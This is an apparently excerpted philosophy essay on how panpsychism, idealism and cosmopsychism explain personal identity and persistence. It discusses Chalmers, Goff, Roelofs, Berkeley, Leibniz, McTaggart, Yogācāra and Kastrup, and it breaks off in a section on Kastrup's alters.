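Hume, Strawson and the Buddhists all doubted that anything inside a person stays the same for a lifetime. But if panpsychism is true, you may be made of a vast number of subjects that last far longer. An electron in your brain probably existed billions of years before you were born and will probably still exist after your death. Many panpsychists believe it has some simple kind of experience, which would make it a subject.

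On most versions of panpsychism, you aren't any one of the small subjects, such as electrons, that make up your body. You can feel a warm steering wheel and hear a song at the same time, which an electron presumably can't. You also gain and lose particles whenever you eat or breathe, so you can't persist by keeping the same small subjects. Panpsychists therefore have to explain how small subjects combine into one person at a single time, which is called the combination problem, before they can say what makes that person persist.

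### Why subjects don't seem to add up

In *The Principles of Psychology*, William James imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a sentence. However close together they stand, and however hard each man thinks of his word, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. Chalmers, in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, turns this thought into an argument against constitutive panpsychism, the view that your experience consists of nothing more than the experiences of your smallest parts and the relations between those parts. Slightly simplified, it runs:

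1. If constitutive panpsychism is true, the existence of many small subjects with certain experiences guarantees the existence of a further, larger subject.
2. The existence of some subjects with certain experiences never guarantees the existence of a further subject.
3. So constitutive panpsychism is false.

The case for premise 2 resembles the zombie argument. It seems conceivable that the particles in your brain, arranged exactly as they are now, each have their own experience without there being any larger subject. Chalmers calls a creature with such a brain a panpsychist zombie. Many panpsychists rejected physicalism because ordinary zombies are conceivable, so they can't easily reply that panpsychist zombies may be impossible even if they are conceivable.

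James thought that minds don't combine because nothing does. On his view, water is just hydrogen and oxygen atoms in new positions, and the "combination" exists only in its effects on other things. Few philosophers now agree, so to deny that minds combine they need a reason to think that subjects are special. Goff, in *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem*, once compared subjects with Lego. Seven stacked bricks make a tower, but seven subjects who each see one colour of the spectrum could apparently exist without anyone who sees white. Goff now accepts that someone could deny the tower's existence without contradiction. He thinks the difference is that we don't fully understand what plastic is just by having the concept of it, whereas we know what pain is by feeling it. What we can conceive about experiences is therefore a better guide to what is possible.

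Coleman (2014), in *The Real Combination Problem*, argues that subjects can't combine. Suppose Red sees only red, Blue sees only blue, and together they make up a larger subject that sees both. If Red still exists, Red's point of view should be part of the larger one. But seeing red and nothing else doesn't seem to be part of seeing red and blue together. Perhaps Red and Blue affect each other, so that each of the three subjects now has its own experience of purple. But Coleman finds it impossible to imagine the larger subject's single point of view as made up of the other two. Or perhaps only one point of view survives, and it belongs either to its original subject or to a new subject that has inherited it. In either case, nothing has combined.

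"Nothing else" may not describe part of Red's experience. Red sees no blue but isn't aware of its absence, and Red could still see no blue even if Red's experience were also part of a larger one. Coleman needs the stronger claim that a point of view by its nature shuts out everything beyond it.

Coleman advises panpsychists to keep the qualities and give up the small subjects. On this view, called neutral monism, particles have qualities such as redness, but nobody experiences them until a more complex system becomes aware of them. According to Chalmers, Coleman explains this awareness in terms of its function. You would then presumably persist for as long as the system that makes you aware of things lasts, which is close to what a functionalist or a defender of the brain view might say.

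### A bond between subjects

Goff keeps the small subjects and accepts that their existence alone doesn't guarantee a larger one, just as the parts of an engine don't make an engine unless someone puts them together in the right way. He suggests that subjects produce a further subject when they stand in a particular relation, phenomenal bonding. He admits that we don't know what this relation is like in itself. Physics describes only the structure of the relations between things, and each of us can introspect only one subject, so we never observe two subjects bonding. Phenomenal bonding might be the inner nature of a relation we already know from outside, such as distance in space.

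Miller (2018) argues in the thesis *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism* that we do have an idea of the bond. Miller thinks it is co-consciousness, the relation that joins the warmth and the song. If this relation held between the experiences of two small subjects, someone would have to have both experiences.

Siddharth objected to both proposals in *Against Phenomenal Bonding* (2021) and continued the exchange in *Are Composite Subjects Possible?* (2024). Siddharth pointed out that every case of co-consciousness we know of is between experiences of one subject. Miller replied that you are made of smaller subjects, so when you look inward you already observe a relation between subjects. This reply assumes that a subject can be made of subjects, which Siddharth doubts. Siddharth thinks Goff and Miller explain how subjects might combine without showing that they can. Each of us seems to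 be a single thing whose experiences nobody else can have. Miller sees no reason to trust this appearance, but Siddharth thinks we should assume it is true of all subjects until someone gives us a clear idea of one that isn't like this.

Siddharth concedes that this appeal to how subjects seem could itself be accused of begging the question. It also relies on very few examples. We know what it is like to be a human being, but we have no idea whether a subject inside a human being would notice that it was sharing an experience.

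If there is such a bond, it is natural to think that you exist for as long as it holds your parts together. But the bond may join too many parts or too few. Chalmers points out that relations such as distance connect everything in the universe, so if one of them is the bond and bonding is transitive, there may be just one gigantic subject. If bonding isn't transitive, and each bonded pair makes its own subject, there will be far too many subjects, none of them much like you. A bond that stops at the edge of your brain would be ideal, but no basic relation in physics seems to do that.

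Sleep causes further trouble. If the bond is a relation like distance, it still holds between your particles while you sleep. You would survive the night, which solves the bridge problem, but you would apparently also be having experiences all night. If the bond breaks whenever you lose consciousness, the subject it produced disappears too, and the panpsychist needs some other reason to say that the subject who wakes up is you.

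The bond also holds only between subjects that exist at the same time. The bonded group of particles in your bed tomorrow will differ slightly from tonight's group, and neither Goff's nor Miller's proposal implies that the two groups are the same person. A panpsychist could add that enough of the particles must stay, or that the experience must continue without a break, but people who aren't panpsychists propose the same conditions.

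### Subjects within subjects

Goff also asks when subjects combine. Common sense suggests that they combine when particles form an organism or a brain. But there is no exact moment at which a sperm and an egg become a zygote, so on this answer there would be moments when it was indeterminate whether a new subject existed. We can accept that "tall" is vague, because we could draw the line at six feet or at six feet one without changing anyone's height. It is harder to accept that whether someone is having an experience depends on where we draw a line.

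In *Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe*, Roelofs responds with universalism, the view that whenever part of a thing has an experience, the whole thing has it. Roelofs argues that a continuous series of arrangements connects matter arranged like a brain to matter arranged like a table leg, so if a brain inherits consciousness from its parts, a table leg does too. The air in your room is then conscious, as are the solar system and the whole made up of you and that air.

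This doesn't mean that every new grouping of things adds consciousness to the world. Schwitzgebel (2021), in a review of Roelofs's 2019 book *Combining Minds*, explains this by comparing consciousness with mass. If you weigh 70 kilos and your brain weighs 1.5, you and your brain together still weigh 70, because your brain's mass is already part of yours. In the same way, your brain's experience is already part of yours. Roelofs has to reject the idea that an experience can belong to only one subject, but thinks that idea is plausible only for subjects that don't overlap.

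A table is conscious only in a very thin sense, and can't notice, remember or want anything. For the richer kind of consciousness that people usually care about, Roelofs gives a condition that comes in degrees. A whole shares in what a part's experience does to the extent that this experience responds to, controls and is coordinated with what happens in the rest of the whole. Your brain meets this condition well, while the whole made up of you and your table barely meets it.

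On this view, hardly anything about your survival can depend on the thin kind of consciousness. If every collection of particles is a subject, the particles that make up your brain tonight will still form a subject after your cremation, when some are in the atmosphere and some are in the sea. That collection may be conscious, but few people would call this survival. The collection also doesn't stay with you while you are alive, because much of it will have left your body by next year. If you last for decades, you must be something that passes from one collection to another, and what stays roughly the same is how the particles work together. The limits of a person are therefore a matter of degree, in both space and time.

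### Subjects that give way

Another way to avoid having subjects within subjects is to say that the small ones disappear. William Seager has proposed that small subjects fuse into a larger one that replaces them. In the doctoral thesis *Combining Minds*, Roelofs (2015) doesn't count this as combination, because the small subjects and the larger one exist at different times.

Chalmers similarly objects that if the small subjects have gone, your experience can't consist of theirs. They may have caused you to exist, but you are now a basic thing in your own right. Coleman compares subjects with waves. Two waves can merge into a bigger one because both consist of water, which remains. If being a subject is as basic as panpsychists say, subjects have no underlying material that could remain when they end. Coleman concludes that the larger subject would simply emerge, but many people became panpsychists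 because they didn't believe that consciousness could emerge.

Fusion makes it easy to say when you began, but harder to explain how you survive taking in new matter, as you do when you eat. If every subject that enters a fusion ceases to exist, then you should cease to exist when a new particle joins the matter that supports your experience, because you are a subject and you fuse with it. A new subject should then replace you. The obvious reply is that you absorb the particle, because your point of view survives. But then we need a rule for deciding when a subject absorbs something and when it gives way to a new subject, and the sizes of the subjects won't always provide one.

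The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory includes a rule about overlapping subjects. In this theory, each system has an amount of integrated information, which is roughly how much the system does as a whole beyond what its parts do separately. The exclusion rule, as Chalmers roughly states it, is that a system is conscious only if it neither contains nor belongs to a system with more integrated information.

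Suppose that surgeons connect Ruth's brain to Daniel's, one nerve fibre at a time. For simplicity, assume each brain scores 10 throughout. The pair of brains scores 2 after the first few fibres, then 6, then 9. So far each brain scores higher than the pair, so Ruth and Daniel are conscious and the pair isn't. A few more fibres take the pair to 11. Now the pair is conscious and neither brain is conscious on its own. One subject has replaced two, although hardly anything changed inside either skull.

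The rule determines how many subjects there are at each stage, but not who they are. Daniel has as good a claim as Ruth to be the larger subject, and they can't both be it. Perhaps they have both ceased to exist. But if the surgeons then cut the last few fibres, there would again be two subjects, with Ruth's and Daniel's brains, and it would be strange to deny that they were Ruth and Daniel. Suppose instead that the surgeons had connected Ruth's brain to a small memory chip. The brain and chip together might score higher than the brain alone, in which case the conscious system would again be a new one, but hardly anyone would say that Ruth had died. We naturally decide these cases by how much of Ruth's psychology or brain continues, which the theory doesn't measure.

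The exclusion rule also makes consciousness depend on a thing's surroundings. Chalmers notes that two systems could be internally identical while only one is conscious, because the other belongs to something more integrated. As with the rule against branching, a subject could then end because of something outside it, in this case a few new connections that make it part of a more integrated system.

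Philosophers disagree about whether the theory is a form of panpsychism. Schwitzgebel says it comes close. Chalmers thinks it can be read as emergent panpsychism, on which laws of nature produce larger subjects that don't consist of smaller ones. The exclusion rule means that no smaller system within the conscious part of your brain is conscious while you are. You wouldn't be made of subjects, so the theory avoids the combination problem.

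### Two brains, joined slowly

Roelofs's book includes a detailed story about two minds that slowly merge. In Schwitzgebel's simplified version, someone connects them in steps as small as you like, perhaps over months, until there is one mind that may be just like an ordinary person's. If the number of minds drops from two to one at a single step, a tiny physical change makes an enormous difference. If it drops gradually, at some point there must be one and a half minds, or no definite number. Roelofs replies that the amount of integration changes but the number of subjects never does, because every combination of things was a subject all along.

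We can use Ruth and Daniel to see what this means for survival. Before the first connection, they are two people. On Roelofs's view, the pair is also a subject, but so is the pair of Ruth and her kettle, and neither pair has plans of its own.

After a few weeks, Ruth can faintly taste Daniel's coffee, much as each of the Hogan twins reportedly senses what the other tastes. Roelofs can say that Ruth and Daniel share an experience. Each still has a separate life to plan and remember, and nobody would think that either had died.

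By the middle of the year, each remembers the other's childhood and acts on what the other notices, but they still want different things. Roelofs's *Composite Subjectivity and Psychological Conflict* describes a similar case, in which Jekyll and Hyde are both awake in one body and have no secrets from each other. When Jekyll realises that somebody defenceless is in the next room, Hyde jumps up to take advantage. They share all their beliefs but almost none of their desires. Roelofs counts three subjects here: Jekyll, Hyde and a less unified subject that contains them both. By the same count, Ruth and Daniel have both survived so far, and a third person who contains them both has begun to form.

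At the end of the year there is one set of memories and one set of plans, so this is fission in reverse. The final person is psychologically continuous with both Ruth and Daniel, and both of their streams of consciousness flow into that person's, but one person can't be identical with two. Someone who accepts Parfit's rule against branching will also need a rule against merging, which implies that neither Ruth nor Daniel has survived.

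The speed of the operation can matter too. Suppose that the final person has 600 of Ruth's thousand memories, plans and other features, and 400 of Daniel's. If the surgeons operate overnight, Ruth keeps more than half of her features, which is enough for strong connectedness on Parfit's measure. Daniel keeps less than half, so the final person is Ruth. If the surgeons take a year, neither of them loses much on any one day, so overlapping chains of strong connectedness lead from both of them to the final person. The final person can't be both and so, under the extended rule, is neither. This implies that Ruth would survive the sudden operation but not the gradual one, which is hard to believe.

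Roelofs distinguishes between a *substrate*, the physical thing that supports a mind, and a *persona*, the pattern of memories, beliefs and desires that it supports. At the end of the year, Ruth's brain still exists as part of a bigger system and is still conscious in the thin sense, but her persona has blended with Daniel's. Whether she has survived depends on whether she was the substrate or the persona, and Roelofs thinks both have some claim to be what we mean by "us".

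Universalism therefore settles Schwitzgebel's question about the number of subjects but not Ruth's question about whether she will survive. As Schwitzgebel says, if you want to count people whose minds work as a unit, the count will still be indeterminate at some stages. At those stages there may be no answer to whether Ruth has gone, as with Parfit's club.

### Entangled subjects

In *Self-consciousness and personal identity in quantum panprotopsychism*, the physicists Gambini and Pullin (2025) propose that quantum mechanics solves both the combination problem and the problem of personal identity. They start from panprotopsychism, the view that the smallest things have features that aren't conscious themselves but make up consciousness when suitably organised. They think the combination problem arises only because philosophers assume that the properties of a whole always follow from those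 of its parts, as in classical physics.

This isn't true of entangled particles. Two particles can be entangled so that the pair has a definite total spin while neither particle has a definite spin of its own. Describing the state of *n* such particles takes 2ⁿ numbers, so ten particles need 1,024, and most of this information is about the whole group. In Gambini and Pullin's view, when two "proto-subjects" become entangled, they lose their individuality and the whole entangled system becomes one new subject. This is a kind of fusion, but with a physical process behind it. Your consciousness would belong to an entangled system connected to the neurons in your brain.

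On their account, a later person is you if the organisation of that person's brain developed from the organisation of yours, your experiences were that person's experiences, and your acts were that person's acts. In physical terms, they say, the last two conditions amount to a single unbroken sequence of states of the entangled system. The same matter isn't required, so in principle you could travel by teletransporter.

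They claim that nobody could duplicate you. According to the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, no process can exactly copy an unknown quantum state and leave the original unchanged. A teletransporter would therefore have to destroy the original state to recreate it on Mars. If surgeons divided your brain, the entangled system might stay whole in one half, and the person with that half would be you. If the system had extended across both halves, the operation would destroy it, and neither person would be you.

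This gives a definite answer in the fission case without positing a soul. But Lefty and Righty could still wake up with your memories and plans, and we could still ask, with Parfit, why it should matter which of them, if either, has your quantum state. The second and third conditions are also circular as they stand, for much the same reason Butler gave against the memory theory. The physical version avoids this circularity, so the account depends mostly on the entangled system.

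The brain may not contain the entangled states that Gambini and Pullin's view requires. They say these states must be robust enough to last in the brain and interact with its neurons, and they mention a speculative model by Matthew Fisher in which certain molecules could support them. Chalmers, discussing quantum versions of panpsychism in general, doubts that the brain contains the stable entanglement they need. He also points out that the structure of a quantum state looks nothing like the structure of our experience.

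### Outlived by your particles

Leibniz thought that each of us is a single simple thing. A panpsychist could similarly say that you are one small subject, such as a particular quark in your brain. You would then survive exactly as long as the quark did, perhaps for billions of years after your body died. Chalmers thinks this view is best put aside. The quark is presumably just like every other quark of its kind, so if it has your experiences, the others should have them too, including those outside your body. It is also hard to see how anything so simple could have an experience as complicated as reading a page.

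Without that view, a panpsychist has no more reason than a physicalist to expect to survive death. The particles in a dead brain may go on having whatever experiences they had before, but none of them remembers your life, and together they no longer support anyone who does. If they were conscious all along, their consciousness can't be what you lose when you die. Death ends a way the particles worked together, which a panpsychist can describe as psychological continuity, as the organisation of a living brain, or as a stream of experience that needs one of these to continue. People who reject panpsychism can give the same accounts.

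## Idealism with many minds

Panpsychists place experience within the physical world, whereas many idealists say that a body exists only because minds have certain experiences. If bodies depend on minds in this way, a living body or brain can't be what fundamentally keeps a person in existence, though it can still be excellent evidence of who someone is. Idealists who believe in many minds therefore look for something mental that makes a person persist, but they disagree about what it is, and even about whether it is a self.

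In *Some Dogmas of Religion* (1906), the Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart argued against identifying people with the activity of their bodies. If Anna is an activity of her body, as digestion is, and her body is only a set of events in conscious lives, then Anna is a set of events in somebody's life. If that life is her own, she is a set of events in herself, which is absurd. If it is Ben's, then by the same reasoning Ben is a set of events in Carla's life, and so on without end. McTaggart admitted that something outside us causes our sensations, and that we might be products of that cause instead. But he saw no reason to think that we are, or that the cause is anything other than mental.

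### Berkeley's spirits

For Berkeley, the world contains only minds, which he called spirits, and the ideas they perceive. A gardener's cherry tree is a collection of ideas, and when the gardener goes home, the tree continues to exist because God perceives it. Ideas can't do anything, so something active must produce them. Your own mind is one such thing, because you can picture a beach whenever you like. Berkeley concluded that you are a simple, undivided being that perceives and acts.

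Berkeley thought you are naturally immortal, because things in nature perish by breaking into parts and a spirit has no parts. On his view, your body's decay is only a change in what minds perceive, so neither decay nor disease can destroy your mind, though God still could.

Sleep looks like a problem for this view, because Berkeley thought that for a spirit, to exist is to perceive and act. His answer depends on an unusual theory of time, set out in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710). He could make no sense of time apart from the succession of ideas in a mind. If time passed independently of ideas, he would have to believe either that he went for ages without a thought or that he kept ceasing to exist, and he found both absurd. He concluded that the number of ideas and actions that follow one another in a mind determines how long it lasts, and that "the soul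 always thinks".

Suppose you sleep without dreaming from midnight to eight while your wife sits up reading. She has thousands of ideas during the night and you have none. In *Berkeley and the Separate State of the Soul*, Jakapi (2007) says that for Berkeley each soul has its own time. On this view, no time passes for you between your last thought at night and your first in the morning, so you have no gap to survive.

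On this view, the resurrection comes in the next moment after death, a paradox Berkeley mentioned in a 1730 letter to the American philosopher Samuel Johnson. In Jakapi's example, someone who dies in 2007 and rises in 4007 notices no delay. But Berkeley had also told Johnson that a soul without a body could have new ideas in the meantime, perceiving colours without eyes. If it did, the resurrection would not come next. Jakapi suggests that these ideas don't belong to the succession that makes up the soul's time. This is hard to accept, because if time is nothing but a succession of ideas in a mind, any such succession should count as time.

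Berkeley's theory of time also presupposes the identity we wanted it to explain. He measures a mind's duration by the ideas that follow one another "in that same spirit". Your first idea this morning directly follows your last idea of last night only if one spirit has both. If God had annihilated you at midnight and created another spirit at eight with your memories, that spirit wouldn't have noticed a gap either. Berkeley may have shown that a spirit needn't survive a period without thought, but he hasn't explained what makes this morning's spirit the same as last night's.

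### A system of floating ideas

Berkeley raised an objection to his own view in *Dialogues between Hylas and Philonous* (1713). He held that we have no idea of a spirit, because ideas are passive and so can't resemble one. Hylas, who begins the book defending matter, argues that if Philonous can believe in spiritual substance without having an idea of it, he can't reject material substance for lack of an idea.

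Philonous, who speaks for Berkeley, answers that he rejects matter because it involves a contradiction. Matter is supposed to perceive nothing and yet have ideas existing in it. A perceiving thing that has ideas involves no contradiction, and we each know by reflection that we are such a thing.

Hylas then says that, on these principles, Philonous is "only a system of floating ideas", with no substance to support them. Hume defended a similar view a generation later. Philonous replies that he, the same self, perceives both colours and sounds. Since a colour can't perceive a sound, or a sound a colour, he concludes that he must be distinct from both.

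Philonous answers the first charge well. It is hard to know what people mean when they say that matter "supports" qualities, but a spirit supports ideas by perceiving them, and we know what perceiving is. Berkeley can therefore reject material substance and keep spirits without a double standard.

His answer to the second charge is weaker. Hylas could agree that a colour can't perceive a sound, but deny that anything has to perceive them both. Perhaps they just occur together in one experience, as Dainton's co-conscious experiences do. Berkeley also makes it difficult to say what a spirit is beyond its mental life, since he thinks we can't separate its existence from its thinking even in imagination. In a private notebook, he had tried out the view that a mind is only a collection of perceptions.

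Berkeley's best reply is that acts of will aren't ideas. When you picture a beach, your act of producing the picture is distinct from the picture itself. But even if this act makes you aware of yourself as an agent, you are aware only of an agent acting now. You can't tell from that awareness whether the same agent pictured a beach yesterday.

### The King of China

Leibniz also thought that the basic things are simple and mind-like. He called them monads, and he argued in *The Monadology* that everything else is a collection of them. Because a monad has no parts, it can begin only by creation and end only by annihilation. Kant later objected to arguments of this kind, saying that something without parts could still fade away, as a light can dim to nothing.

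Berkeley removed the gap in a dreamless night, whereas Leibniz filled it with perceptions too faint and confused for the sleeper to notice. In the *Discourse on metaphysics* (1686), he compared our confused perceptions to the murmur of the sea, in which we can't pick out the sounds of the countless waves that make it up. He argued that a perception can come only from an earlier perception, as a motion can come only from an earlier motion. You have perceptions as soon as you wake, so you must have had some just before. A physicalist will answer that a brain state could cause the first perception of the day. An idealist who thinks a brain is only something minds perceive can't give that answer.

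Leibniz held that the self lasts through every night's sleep and even through death, but he didn't think this was enough to make immortality worth having. He gave the example of suddenly becoming King of China on condition that you forgot everything you had been. In practice, this would be the same as if God annihilated you and created a King of China in your place, and you would have no reason to want it. The survival that matters to morality and religion therefore requires memory. Leibniz believed that God would preserve memory too, although sleep and fainting can suspend it.

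Leibniz distinguishes the identity of a soul from the identity of a person. Heo and Rickless (2025), in *Is Leibniz's Theory of 'I' Coherent?*, discuss Margaret Wilson's charge that the two conflict. Leibniz held that I am a particular soul, which means I can't exist without it. But in his *New Essays*, a reply to Locke, he seems to allow that God could transfer my consciousness to another soul. One solution they offer is that "I" sometimes refers to a soul and sometimes to a person, so that in such a transfer the soul stays behind while the person moves. This is consistent, but it doesn't settle whether my self-interest should follow the soul or the person.

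The example is also less decisive than it looks. Suppose the offer were instead that you will lose your memory and wake up in a Chinese dungeon, where you will be tortured. If forgetting is equivalent to annihilation, you have no more to fear than if the prisoner were a stranger. But this is close to the second of Williams's cases, in which most people remain afraid. Perhaps being king appeals to us mainly because of what we could do for the people and plans we already care about, while pain is bad even without such attachments. Memory could then matter a great deal to the value of good fortune without being necessary for survival or self-interested fear.

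In 1910 a writer in The Spectator called Leibniz's verdict false but thought nobody could refute it by logic. The writer turned to McTaggart for support.

### McTaggart's forgetful selves

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John M. E. McTaggart*, McTaggart believed that reality consists entirely of persons, who perceive one another. He was an atheist and did not count God among them. He also believed that time is unreal, so every self is eternal and, strictly speaking, nobody has a past or a future life. But some false statements about time fit reality better than others. Saying that the First World War came after the American Civil War is better than saying the reverse, and McTaggart thought it was similarly well founded to say that we lived before birth and will live again.

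Since we remember no earlier lives, McTaggart expected that we wouldn't remember this one in the next. A self without a body might be in "suspended animation" between two lives, but he thought this no harder to accept than dreamless sleep. The lives would belong to one person because each would shape the character with which the next began.

A critic could say that being reborn without memory is just like being annihilated and replaced by someone of exactly the same character. McTaggart replied that such a replacement is impossible, because a self has no hidden nature apart from its qualities. If the new self had exactly the qualities you would have had, it would be you. His reply relies on the principle that no two things can be exactly alike. Suppose Lefty and Righty wake up after fission in matching rooms, each with exactly the character and sensations you would have had. McTaggart has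 to say either that they are one self or that the case is impossible.

He also denied that memory is needed to make future lives valuable. In *Human Pre-Existence* (1904), he wrote that memory is useful mainly because it makes us wiser, more virtuous and more loving, and that the past can do this even after we have forgotten it. A man who has often resisted a temptation is stronger for it even if he can't recall the occasions. Old friends have forgotten most of their conversations, but those conversations deepened the friendship. McTaggart thought friends would meet again, since in a universe of spirits people are near each other because they love each other, and not the other way round. He accepted that this hope depends on idealism, because friends would be very unlikely to find each other if chance or mechanical laws determined where people were born.

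McTaggart added that we value our present lives without remembering any earlier ones, so a future life could be good in the same way. Leibniz could agree, since he was asking whether the king's life would be worth anything to the person who accepted the offer, not whether the king would enjoy it. McTaggart conceded that nobody could prove a man wrong if he cared no more about his own future after losing his memory than about a stranger's, but he didn't believe most people felt that way.

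If only a character passes from one life to the next, it is also hard to see why the same self has to come with it. One could hold that character carries over without a lasting self, which is roughly the view Yogācāra Buddhists took.

### A store without an owner

The Yogācāra school developed in India between about the third and fifth centuries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "mind-only" among the school's characteristic doctrines. But Closer to Truth's *Yogācāra's Mind-Only* notes that scholars still disagree about whether the school denied that anything exists outside the mind or only set the question aside to describe experience.

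If a person is only a series of momentary states, it is hard to say what dispositions consist of. A man can remain bad-tempered through an afternoon in which he has no angry thoughts. Dreamless sleep makes the problem harder, as does a form of deep meditation in which, according to Buddhist tradition, all perception and feeling stop, sometimes for days. With no mental activity during that time, nothing mental can cause the meditator's next thought.

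The school's answer was the store-consciousness, which the encyclopedia entry *Ālaya-Vijñāna* describes as a conception of unconscious mental processes. Past actions leave "seeds" in it, which later ripen into experiences and habits. Suppose a monk who hates the sound of drums enters this meditative state on Monday and comes out on Wednesday. On Tuesday he has no thoughts about drums. But each moment of his store-consciousness produces the next, along with its seeds, so when a drum sounds on Wednesday he winces as he always did. This answers the bridge problem because the series never breaks, although the monk cannot feel what continues.

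Historians disagree about why Buddhists introduced the idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Yogācāra* reports that Lambert Schmithausen and Hartmut Buescher differ over whether this meditative state made the store-consciousness necessary. Buescher points out that an earlier school, the Sautrāntikas, already explained such gaps by holding that body and mind each carry seeds of the other, so the mind could restart from the body. He thinks the store-consciousness became unavoidable only within an idealist theory. If he is right, these Buddhists faced the same difficulty as Leibniz, since a body can preserve a sleeper's temper overnight only if it is more than an appearance to minds.

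Critics suspected that the store-consciousness was a self under another name. Each person has their own. It continues through sleep, death and rebirth and carries the results of the person's actions, which is much of what people wanted a self for. In the *Saṃdhinirmocana Sūtra*, a scripture of the school that defended the idea, the Buddha explains that he hasn't taught this doctrine to the foolish in case they take it for a self. The school attributed this mistake to a "defiled mind", which constantly looks at the store-consciousness and thinks "I". According to Buddhism Today, rival Buddhists of the Madhyamaka school regarded the store-consciousness as an unwarranted addition to the traditional list of kinds of consciousness.

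The charge is only partly fair. The store-consciousness does the job of a self, but it is itself a series, whereas Berkeley's spirit is a single thing that has ideas. Waldron (2023) explains in *Alayavijnana as keystone dharma* that the store-consciousness arises moment by moment from causes, including the ordinary kinds of awareness that it influences in turn.

A more serious difficulty is explaining what makes two of these streams distinct. A physicalist can say that your dispositions and your neighbour's are in different skulls. A Yogācāra idealist can appeal only to causal connections, but Vasubandhu also held that minds influence one another directly. The idealist therefore has to explain why your influence on your neighbour doesn't make the two of you one stream, which is the Nyāya critics' problem of the teacher and the pupil again.

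### Present-day idealists

Howard Robinson, who criticised Swinburne's argument about the word "I", defends a view close to Berkeley's in *Perception and Idealism* (2022). He has also argued that each of us is a simple, immaterial subject. Suppose a carpenter had used different wood for part of your table. If he had changed one leg, we would probably call it the same table. If he had changed half the wood, we could call it the same table or not, because there is nothing more to know than how much wood the two tables have in common. Now suppose the sperm from which you developed had contained some different molecules. Somebody would have been born, and Robinson thinks there must be a fact about whether it would have been you. He thinks it makes no sense to say that the child's experiences would have been partly yours.

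This argument is about who might have existed, but it also bears on persistence, because if you are simple in this way, you can't partly survive an operation. Idealists have an extra reason to find the contrast between people and tables attractive. If tables are built out of experiences, it is no surprise that our ways of sorting experiences leave some questions about tables open. It would be odd to say the same about minds, since minds have to exist before anyone can sort anything. Still, like Swinburne, Robinson relies on the conviction that such questions about people always have an answer.

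Helen Yetter-Chappell's idealism doesn't need such subjects. In *Idealism Without God* (2017), she starts with Berkeley's God and removes the will and the intellect, leaving a vast unified experience of the world from every point of view. A tree is part of this experience. When you look at the tree, part of the experience that makes it up also becomes part of your mind. If a mind is just a set of experiences unified with one another, its persistence presumably depends on the stream of consciousness, and the bridge problem arises every night.

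Yetter-Chappell can give an explanation of how you persist through sleep that seems unavailable to Leibniz and the Yogācāra Buddhists. On her view, the physical world doesn't consist of your experiences or mine, so your brain stays intact all night whether or not any person perceives it. She could say that your brain keeps your memories and your capacity for experience while you sleep, and that the laws connecting brains with minds restart your stream of consciousness in the morning. The basis of your persistence would be mental, because your brain is made of experience. But a surgeon would still have to ask the same questions about neurons to learn which operations you could survive.

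## One universal consciousness

On Yetter-Chappell's view, the world is one vast experience, but you and your neighbour still have separate minds. Other philosophers hold that a single consciousness underlies every mind. On such views, the consciousness underlying your mind existed before your birth and will exist after your death. But it will also be what remains of everyone else, so it isn't obvious that *you* would survive.

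EPFL's *Open individualism* traces the idea to the Upanishads, the ancient Hindu scriptures that contain the phrase "Tat tvam asi", or "You are that". The Advaita Vedānta school of Indian philosophy took this to mean that each person's innermost self is identical with *brahman*, the one ultimate reality, which is pure consciousness. On this view, we think we are many because we confuse this self with a body and a mind. Advaita philosophers also held that consciousness continues in dreamless sleep, so the self exists without interruption. They compared people to clay pots. Each pot seems to contain its own space, but there is only one space, and breaking a pot destroys none of it. However, the pot stands for everything that distinguishes you from your neighbour, and that is destroyed when the pot breaks.

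Present-day cosmopsychists, such as Freya Mathews, Itay Shani and Philip Goff, say that the universe as a whole is conscious and is more basic than the minds within it. They avoid the combination problem because they don't build people's minds out of smaller ones. In *The Universe in Consciousness*, Kastrup (2018) distinguishes two forms of the view. In the first, the universe has physical features as well as experiences, so it is a kind of panpsychism. Mathews and Goff are closest to this form. In the second, which is idealist, the physical universe is only how a universal consciousness appears to minds like ours. Kastrup places Shani and himself here. Most readers count Advaita as idealist too.

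### How one mind could hold many

All these views face the decombination problem, which is to explain how one universal consciousness could contain many separate subjects. Suppose you have toothache while your neighbour enjoys a song. If the universal consciousness has both experiences together, it feels the ache with the song, whereas you feel the ache without the song. If Coleman is right that seeing only red can't be part of seeing red and blue together, your point of view can't be part of a universal one either. But if the universal consciousness doesn't have the two experiences together, it is hard to say what makes it one consciousness.

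Shani compares each subject to a vortex in an ocean. As Kastrup explains the proposal, a vortex gets its capacity for experience and its basic sense of being an "I" from the whole ocean, and its particular character from what happens locally. Experience is more intense and focused inside the vortex, so the subject becomes absorbed in its own concerns and doesn't notice what connects it to everything else. The smallest vortices are particles, and these combine into people. Kastrup objects that focus doesn't make experience private. While he concentrates on the words he is writing, he can still see the edge of his visual field. He also sees no reason to break a cosmic subject into particles only to build people out of them again.

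Goff has suggested that our minds are aspects of the universe's mind, much as hue and brightness are aspects of one colour. But a hue has no private point of view, which is the feature of our minds that needs explaining.

### Kastrup's alters

Bernardo Kastrup's theory, analytic idealism, begins with a universal consciousness that has thoughts and feelings but, at first, contains no separate minds. Experiences are related to this consciousness as a dance is to a dancer, since a dance is just the dancer moving.

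In an ordinary mind, one experience leads to another. A smell brings back a memory, and the memory prompts a thought. Kastrup draws this as a network of points joined by arrows, in which you can get from any point to any other. Psychiatrists call a breakdown in these connections dissociation. In the drawing, a cluster of points loses its links with the rest. When a patient's mind divides into what seem to be several personalities, psychiatrists call each one an alter. Kastrup thinks that you and every other living thing are alters of the universal consciousness. On his view, you can't read your neighbour's thoughts because no chain of associations leads from your thoughts to his.

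Kastrup (2017), in *On the Plausibility of Idealism*, compares an alter to database entries that are missing from the index. A search can't find them, but they are still in the database. Likewise, an alter never leaves the consciousness it belongs to.

Thoughts on one side of the boundary that dissociation creates can't call up thoughts on the other, but they can still affect them, just as a feeling you are unaware of can change how you behave. On this theory, you perceive things because universal thoughts affect your boundary from outside, but you don't experience these thoughts as they are. Kastrup borrows Donald Hoffman's comparison with a computer desktop, where a blue rectangle can represent a file that is neither blue nor rectangular. In the same way, the mountain you see is a useful picture of thoughts outside your alter.

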